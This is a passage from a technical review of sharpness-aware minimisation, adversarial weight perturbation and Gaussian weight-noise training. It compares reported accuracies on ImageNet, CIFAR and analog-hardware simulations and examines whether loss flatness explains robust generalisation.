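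Under this formula, the noise in a filter with p weights has a relative size of about σ√p, which can be much larger than σ = 0.01. The largest filters in a ResNet-18 contain 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, so their noise reaches a relative size of 0.68 by the end of training. Noise of similar size reduced accuracy in the robust training experiment. Yet on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that plain noise raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 78.10% to 80.21%, close to SAM's 80.48%. This may be because ordinary networks fit their training images almost perfectly and can fit them less well without losing test accuracy, whereas adversarially trained networks have trouble fitting theirs. Increasing the noise gradually may also have helped.

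The third repair shapes the noise with past gradients. Before the filter scaling, the noise variance for weight i at step t is

$$s_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+0.1\sum_{k<t}0.99^{\,t-k-1}\,g_{k,i}^2}},$$

where g_{k,i} is the gradient for that weight at step k. Recent gradients count most, and a gradient from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one. The algorithm has already computed these gradients, so using them takes no additional passes through the network.

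Shaped noise is smaller on weights with large past gradients, which a worst-case perturbation moves the most. Shaping therefore makes the noise more like the best PAC-Bayes posterior, which has less noise in the directions that affect the loss most, but no closer to SAM or AWP.

### Clean accuracy on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested the repairs on several networks. Their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

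| Training method | Clean accuracy | Gradient computations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.62% | 1 |
| SAM (worst-case search) | 77.15% | 2 |
| Plain noise | 76.77% | 1 |
| Gradient-shaped noise | 77.02% | 1 |
| Mixed loss | 77.82% | 2 |
| Mixed loss and gradient-shaped noise | 78.04% | 2 |

These accuracies were measured on clean images, and none of the networks was trained on attacked images. The results therefore don't show that the repairs would make noise competitive with AWP in robust accuracy.

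Plain noise gave less than a third of SAM's accuracy gain. Shaping the noise brought accuracy within 0.13 points of SAM with half the computation, and mixing in the noise-free loss raised it above SAM. Both steps also helped on the other three ImageNet networks. Results on smaller datasets were less uniform. A ResNet-18 trained with plain noise reached 96.01% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 96.10% from ordinary training. For a WideResNet-28-10, SAM stayed slightly ahead of the best noise method on both CIFAR datasets.

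Unlike SAM, the mixed loss can compute its two gradients on different batches, so each update can use twice as many images. This advantage matters on ImageNet, where training usually stops before networks fully converge. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary training run with twice the computation, which would show how much of the gain comes from the extra images.

An experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests that the extra images aren't the main cause there. The mixed loss with shaped noise reached 81.14% accuracy when both gradients used the same batch, against 81.38% when they used different batches. SAM's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, barely above ordinary training, when it computed the perturbation on one batch and the update on another. The perturbation that SAM finds is thus specific to its batch, and Li and colleagues conclude that it acts as little more than noise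 on other images.

### Networks that must tolerate weight noise

Some networks have weight noise in normal use. Analog in-memory computing stores weights as the electrical conductances of memory cells, which saves energy but introduces random errors. Developers of these networks want low average loss on new data under weight noise, which is the quantity on the left-hand side of a PAC-Bayes bound. Training with noise should therefore be most likely to have an advantage in this setting.

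In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with either Gaussian weight noise or SAM, without attacks on the inputs. They then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights and measured test accuracy. In both training and testing, they scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter. Each result is an average over three trained networks, with ten noise draws each.

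Earlier work on analog hardware assumed that training noise should match the noise in use. Jacobson and colleagues argue for more noise in training, on the basis of a PAC-Bayes bound. Let L be the loss on new data. If σ_train is larger than σ_test and both are small, then with probability at least 1 − τ

$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma_{\text{test}}^2I)}[L(w+u)] \le \mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2I)}[\hat L(w+u)] + \sqrt{\frac{\frac d4\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{d\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\Big)+\frac14+\ln\frac n\tau+2\ln(6n+3d)}{n-1}}.$$

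The proof applies the usual PAC-Bayes bound at σ_train. It also assumes that the Hessian of L has a positive trace, so the loss on new data is lower at σ_test than at σ_train. More noise lowers the penalty, so the bound may be lowest at a noise level above σ_test.

The bound allows extra training noise to help but doesn't say how much to use, and like the earlier bounds it is vacuous for a ResNet-18 unless the noise is several times as long as the weights. The evidence for extra noise therefore has to come from the experiments:

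| Test noise | Ordinary training | Matching noise | Best constant noise | Best constant SAM | Best increasing noise | Best increasing SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.64% | 77.65% | 79.12% | 78.26% | 79.49% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 75.82% | 76.26% | 76.82% | 77.00% | 77.61% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 70.43% | 71.04% | 66.51% | 72.43% | 68.11% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 59.39% | 61.36% | 53.61% | 65.27% | 60.24% |

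In every row, the best constant training noise was larger than the test noise. Its advantage over training noise equal to the test noise was negligible at a test noise of 0.02 but grew to two points at 0.07. At 0.07 the best training noise was 0.08, the largest value tested, so an even larger one might have helped more. Each figure comes from the epoch with the highest noisy test accuracy in its run, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

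SAM outperformed training with the best constant noise when the test noise was small, but did worse when it was large. At a test noise of 0.02 it was 1.5 points ahead, even though noise training directly minimises the noisy loss and SAM doesn't. At 0.07 it was almost eight points behind. The same pattern appeared with Laplace test noise, which produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise.

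A low noisy training loss did not guarantee high noisy test accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, networks trained with noise of 0.08 had the highest training loss at every noise level, yet they did best on new images among the noise-trained networks. This weakens the case for training with noise as a way to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, because the noisy training loss is the bound's data term.

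SAM's failure at large noise seems to come from its training rather than its objective. Jacobson and colleagues found that SAM's best perturbation length hardly changed with the test noise, although longer perturbations should help a network tolerate more noise. The longest perturbation they tried reduced accuracy to 72.34% even without test noise, and to 19.02% with test noise of 0.07. They found that long perturbations quickly drove the weights into flat regions where the gradients were tiny, so training stalled before the loss became low. Large Gaussian noise had a similar but milder effect.

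Starting with no perturbation and increasing it during training reduced the problem. This improved both SAM and noise training at every noise level, with the largest gains where the test noise was largest. It also let SAM use perturbations more than three times as large, but SAM was still five points behind noise training at a test noise of 0.07.

Simulations of two kinds of analog memory gave a similar result. SONOS flash has small errors, and resistive memory has errors about ten times as large. With increasing perturbations, SAM reached 80.84% on the flash memory and noise training reached 78.89%. On the resistive memory, noise training reached 74.33% and SAM reached 66.16%, or 68.42% with a constant perturbation.

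In these experiments, constant training noise lowered accuracy when the hardware had no errors (no test noise), from 79.31% with ordinary training to between 77.05% and 78.96%. Li and colleagues found that noise raised accuracy by two points for the same type of network on the same dataset. They increased the noise gradually, scaled it differently and used other training settings, so whether noise improves clean accuracy depends heavily on such details.

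### What the search costs

How much computation noise saves depends on how many gradients each training step already needs without the search:

| Training method | Gradients with noise | Gradients with the search | Saving from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| Adversarial training, ten-step attack | 11 | 12 | 8% |

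The count leaves out memory use and other overheads, and AWP slowed the training of Wang, Ding and colleagues' vision transformers by much more than the count alone would imply.

The most successful version of noise training would lose even the 8% saving available with a ten-step attack. Its mixed loss needs both a noisy and a noise-free gradient, and for the robust loss each requires its own attack. With ten-step attacks, that makes 22 gradients per training step, compared with AWP's 12. Sharing one set of attacked images would reduce the total to 12, but an attack designed for one set of weights underestimates the robust loss at the other.

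The two gradients in the mixed loss can be computed in parallel because neither depends on the other, whereas SAM has to find its perturbation before it can compute the update. With twice as many processors, the mixed loss therefore takes about as long as ordinary training, although it uses as much computation as SAM.

Noise works best in ordinary training on large datasets. On ImageNet, gradient-shaped noise came close to SAM with half the computation, and the mixed loss did better than SAM with the same computation. Noise also produced more accurate networks than SAM on hardware with large weight errors. In adversarial training with a ten-step attack, noise would save about a twelfth of the computation but lose the 2.6 points of robust accuracy that AWP gained over early stopping. Noise could be more useful with one-step attacks, where it would save a third of the computation, but it would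 first have to improve robust accuracy.

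## Whether flatness explains the gain in robustness

The case for AWP, and for Gaussian weight noise as a substitute, assumes that networks generalise better when their robust loss is flatter. Most of the evidence for this is correlational, and the correlations vary widely with the measure of flatness and the choice of networks. Experiments with different batch sizes also suggest that worst-case training works partly because of something the PAC-Bayes bound leaves out.

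### Sharpness and the gap during training

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang judged flatness from plots. They picked a random direction in weight space, rescaled it to match the size of each filter, and plotted the robust loss of a PreAct ResNet-18 as they moved the weights along it. Ten random directions gave similar curves.

On CIFAR-10, the curves stayed flat until test robustness peaked, then steepened as the robust generalisation gap widened. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, two other datasets, L2-bounded attacks and two other learning-rate schedules. TRADES, MART, RST and early stopping all produced smaller gaps and flatter curves than plain adversarial training, and the curves were flatter for methods with smaller gaps.

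Early stopping gave the flattest curve and the smallest gap, but not the highest test robustness, because it left the network undertrained. Wu, Xia and Wang conclude that flatness improves test robustness only when training robustness is also high.

These plots can't show that sharpness causes the gap. Late in training the network also fits its training images more closely, which could increase both sharpness and the gap. The plots also follow random directions, so they reflect average sharpness, the quantity in the PAC-Bayes bound, more than worst-case sharpness, which AWP minimises. They therefore support average sharpness as an explanation at least as much as they support worst-case sharpness.

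### Both kinds of sharpness on the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues measured the average and worst-case sharpness of the robust loss. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training, and attacked 1,000 test images again after each change to the weights. They calculated average sharpness from ten random perturbations and worst-case sharpness from the most damaging perturbation found in ten searches, scaling both kinds of perturbation to the weights of each layer.

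Across all their networks, average sharpness had a linear correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images, while worst-case sharpness had a correlation of only 0.54. The gap also tended to be smaller in networks with low average sharpness.

The table shows eight of the 19 methods they list results for. Label noise means randomly changing some training labels, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions. Weight clipping limits the size of each weight, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. The sharpness values are for networks trained without early stopping.

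| Training method | Robust test error | Average sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| AWP | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| Label noise | 56.2% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 | 56.5% |
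| SiLU units | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

AWP reduced worst-case sharpness by 59% and average sharpness by 71%. So in practice, training against the worst perturbation also lowers the average that appears in the bound, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. But several methods that never search for a bad weight perturbation reached lower worst-case sharpness than AWP. One reason may be that AWP usually trains with perturbations about seven times longer than the ones in this test.

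Flatness alone doesn't determine robustness. Entropy-SGD had the lowest average sharpness of all 19 methods, yet its robust error was more than four points higher than AWP's. SiLU units increased average sharpness but reduced robust error.

The early-stopping results suggest that sharpness at the end of training mostly reflects robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by robust error. The best group had an average error of 54.3% and an average sharpness of 0.40, while the worst had 61.0% and 1.21. With early stopping, the same two groups averaged 53.6% and 54.4% error, so the gap fell from 6.7 points to 0.8. Sharpness may therefore be a better indicator of how badly a network has overfitted than of how robust it could have become.

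Measurement problems could explain the weaker correlation for worst-case sharpness. Stutz and colleagues note that this measure is more sensitive to the chosen radius, which makes methods harder to compare. They also found no correlation between robustness and the top Hessian eigenvalue, which changes when a network is rescaled.

### A test on 1,344 networks

Researchers had already tested such measures on a large scale in ordinary training. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 networks and compared more than 40 measures. According to Wen and colleagues, measures based on sharpness correlated most strongly with generalisation. But in a follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), every measure was poor at predicting the effect of changing a network's width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes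 measures were reliable in a large share of the settings tested.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran a similar test for adversarial training. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training loss, number of attack steps, batch size, data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and the use of AWP. The gap between training and test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

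They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for perfect disagreement and around 0 for unrelated quantities.

| Measure, computed on the training images | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, clean images | −0.07 |
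| Worst-case sharpness corrected for scale, clean images | 0.04 |
| Worst-case sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 |
| Worst-case sharpness corrected for scale, attacked images | −0.25 |
| Robust training loss | −0.78 |

If sharpness explained the gap, its correlations with the gap would be clearly positive. Correcting for scale barely changed them, so the rescaling problem doesn't explain why they aren't. The average measure from Stutz and colleagues correlated more strongly with the gap (0.36 in absolute value), but it predicted robust test accuracy better (0.42). This helps reconcile the two studies, since Stutz and colleagues compared sharpness mainly with the robust test loss.

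The mix of networks also affects these results. Some of the 1,344 networks had ordinary training, and these usually have almost no robust accuracy on either training or test images, so their gap is small however sharp their loss is. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks that had learned to resist attacks, with a robust training loss of at most 1.5, these measures had little correlation with the gap. The two negative correlations on attacked images rose to −0.02 and −0.03, and the average measure's correlation shrank to 0.15 in magnitude.

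One flatness measure did much better, with a correlation of 0.59 with the gap. It depends on how far the weights can move before accuracy on attacked images changes dramatically. Kim and colleagues attribute the correlation to how well the measure separates robust networks from non-robust ones. When they grouped networks by robust training loss, the correlation fell to −0.19.

The most relevant comparison for AWP is between networks that differ only in whether they trained with it. For these pairs, the correlation between the gap and worst-case sharpness on attacked images was only 0.08 on average, with or without the correction for scale. The gap's correlation with the accuracy-based measure was 0.61, but its correlation with the robust training loss was about as strong, at −0.59. AWP tends to raise the training loss, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a flatter loss from the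 effect of fitting the training images less closely.

Kim and colleagues even found that, among networks with a low robust training loss and no early stopping, those with lower worst-case sharpness had larger gaps. A likely reason is that cross-entropy flattens as a network becomes confident, as in the top-layer trace formula of Wang, Ding and colleagues. A network that has memorised its training images with high confidence can therefore look flat on those images while doing badly on new ones. Stutz and colleagues measured sharpness mainly on test images, where this is less of a problem. But average sharpness also predicted the robust test loss when they measured it on training images, perhaps because their random perturbations were large enough to disrupt the memorised predictions.

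No measure was reliable in every setting, and all the correlations varied greatly when only one training choice changed. Among networks with similar robust training loss, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input predicted the gap most consistently, with a correlation of −0.35. It also predicted the gap in more than 100 published networks from RobustBench. Xu and Zhang, who proposed the Weight-Curvature Index, also say that a reliable measure of robust generalisation is hard to find.

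### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Confidence causes a related problem when researchers measure flatness around a single image. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tracked how sharply the loss curved with respect to one layer's weights while an attack altered an image. The loss became sharper until the predicted label changed. As the attack continued, the image reached a flat region where the network kept giving the wrong label.

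The top-layer trace formula explains how this can happen, since confident mistakes lower the trace as much as confident correct answers do.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) developed this into a theory in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They derived a formula for flatness in the network's penultimate layer and concluded that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Flatness can limit how much the loss changes close to an image, but it doesn't rule out confident mistakes further away. In experiments on several architectures and datasets, they found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

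This work doesn't test whether flatter networks have smaller robust generalisation gaps. It does show why the attack matters when measuring flatness, since low curvature at the original images is only weak evidence about the loss at attacked ones. AWP avoids part of this problem by perturbing the weights using attacked images and minimising both the loss on those images and its sharpness.

### The small-batch objection

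Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) raise a different objection in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, arguing that the PAC-Bayes bound can't explain SAM's success because the methods the bound supports most directly hardly work.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, without attacks and with batches of 128 images. They compared ordinary training with three kinds of weight perturbation:

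- random noise
- the worst perturbation for the whole training set
- the worst perturbation for each batch of 128 images

Random noise and the full-training-set perturbation reduced test error slightly. Only the batch perturbation, which is standard SAM, reduced it substantially. In a separate run of 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, standard SAM cut test error from 4.75% to 3.94%, although both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly.

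The bound suggests the opposite order. Its data term is the average loss under noise, and replacing this average with a maximum only loosens the bound. Choosing a separate maximum for each batch loosens it again:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat L(w+v) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_B\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le r} L_B(w+v)\Big],$$

where L_B is the loss on batch B. Standard SAM therefore minimises the loosest of the three upper bounds, yet it generalises best.

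The experiment is consistent with the theorem, since a looser bound doesn't have to lead to a worse network, but it undermines the claim that SAM works because it minimises the bound. The same objection applies to AWP, which also fits its perturbation to each batch and whose advantage over random noise follows the same pattern.

The full-training-set result has a weakness, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's algorithm for this objective computes the perturbation from one batch and the update from another, so the perturbation only roughly estimates the worst one for the whole training set. SAM also lost most of its advantage when Li and colleagues used separate batches for these two steps.

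Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation more accurately for a small batch. This was true, but taking ten steps instead of one didn't noticeably improve test error. The second was that small batches change the effect of batch normalisation, but networks with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, still benefited from small batches.

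### Flatter networks with higher error

Batch size was also central to the original argument for flatness. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) found that training with large batches ends at sharper points than training with small ones. Many practitioners had already noticed that models trained with large batches generalise worse, so sharpness seemed a natural explanation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM with batches of 1,024 gave a flatter network than ordinary training with batches of 128, but a higher test error, 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. The SAM network was flatter even when they measured sharpness batch by batch, as SAM does. Lower sharpness went with lower test error only when SAM and ordinary training used the same batch size.

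*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) reports a similar result. With small batches, increasing SAM's radius lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With large batches, it still lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. A small top eigenvalue therefore does not guarantee good generalisation.

### What the worst-case step penalises at each batch size

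These results are weaker evidence against flatness in general if SAM penalises a different kind of sharpness at each batch size. Wen and colleagues prove this for two extreme cases. SAM favours minima with a small top eigenvalue when the batch is the full training set, and minima with a small trace when the batch is a single example. Gaussian noise also penalises the trace.

A short calculation explains the single-example case. Suppose the network has one output and fits every training example perfectly. Near such a minimum, the loss on example i curves in only one direction, the one that changes the network's output on that example. Its Hessian H_i therefore has a single non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. The gradient of the example's loss points along the same direction, so one ascent step finds it. A perturbation of length r raises the loss on that example by about ½r²tr(H_i),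 and averaging over all examples gives

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{tr}(H_i) = \frac{r^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

When each step uses one example, it penalises only that example's steepest direction, but together the steps penalise the total curvature. With the full training set, all the examples share a single perturbation, so each step penalises only the steepest overall direction.

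Gaussian noise adds a penalty of ½σ²tr(H), which matches the single-example penalty when σ = r. But the noise then has standard deviation r in every weight, so for a ResNet-18 the whole noise vector is about 3,300 times as long as SAM's perturbation. SAM's default r is 0.05, while the weights in the network's largest layers typically start training with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so this noise would overwhelm the network. Noise and single-example SAM can therefore penalise the same quantity in theory, but only SAM can do so strongly enough in practice.

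The theorems don't cover batches of 128, which lie between the two extremes. With one output per example, the batch Hessian has at most 128 non-zero eigenvalues, so its top eigenvalue is at least 1/128 of its trace. A worst-case perturbation of the batch therefore always captures some of the total curvature. But SAM uses the gradient in place of the worst direction, and Wen and colleagues note that the gradient doesn't necessarily align with the top eigenvector for batches of intermediate size.

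The proofs also assume a smooth loss, a connected set of minima, and very small perturbations and learning rates. Adversarial training violates some of these conditions. The robust loss has kinks, and in Wu, Xia and Wang's 200-epoch run the network still misclassified 16% of its attacked training images. So the theory suggests what AWP may be doing but doesn't establish it.

### An effect of the training path

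Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that SAM's advantage comes from implicit regularisation, meaning that the training algorithm favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They prove this for a simple model that predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient is

$$\beta_j = a_j^2 - b_j^2$$

and training adjusts a_j and b_j. The model has many more coefficients than training examples, so many different solutions fit perfectly. If all the a_j and b_j start at a small value α, ordinary training tends to find a sparse solution, one in which most coefficients are close to zero. This generalises well when only a few inputs matter.

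For small r, SAM has the same effect as starting from a smaller value, α·exp(−rΔ_j). With p coefficients and n examples, the sum of the Δ_j is typically about

$$p\int_0^\infty \hat L(w(t))\,dt \quad\text{with one example per perturbation, and}\quad \frac pn\int_0^\infty \hat L(w(t))\,dt \quad\text{with all of them}.$$

The effect in the exponent is therefore n times stronger when each example has its own perturbation. In their simulation, single-example SAM generalised much better than ordinary training, while full-batch SAM generalised about as well as ordinary training.

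At a perfect fit, every example has a zero gradient, so SAM's ascent step leaves the weights unchanged. The difference between the methods must therefore come from the path training takes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that better generalisation comes from some other quantity, which only sometimes correlates with sharpness.

In this model, though, the two explanations, sparsity and low average sharpness, agree. If the inputs have similar scales, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is proportional to the sum of a_j² + b_j² over j. For given coefficients β_j, this sum is smallest when either a_j or b_j is zero for each j, and it then equals the sum of the |β_j|. The flattest solution by trace is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which is usually sparse.

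For deep networks, it is harder to say which solutions the training path favours. Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched between ordinary training and SAM at different points. On CIFAR-100, using SAM for up to the first 70% of training and then switching back did no better than never using it. Using SAM only for roughly the last 10% of training clearly reduced the test error, and on CIFAR-10 the weights after SAM lay in the same basin of the loss as those before it. AWP's largest gains also come late in training, when robust overfitting sets in, but the switching experiments did not include attacks on the inputs.
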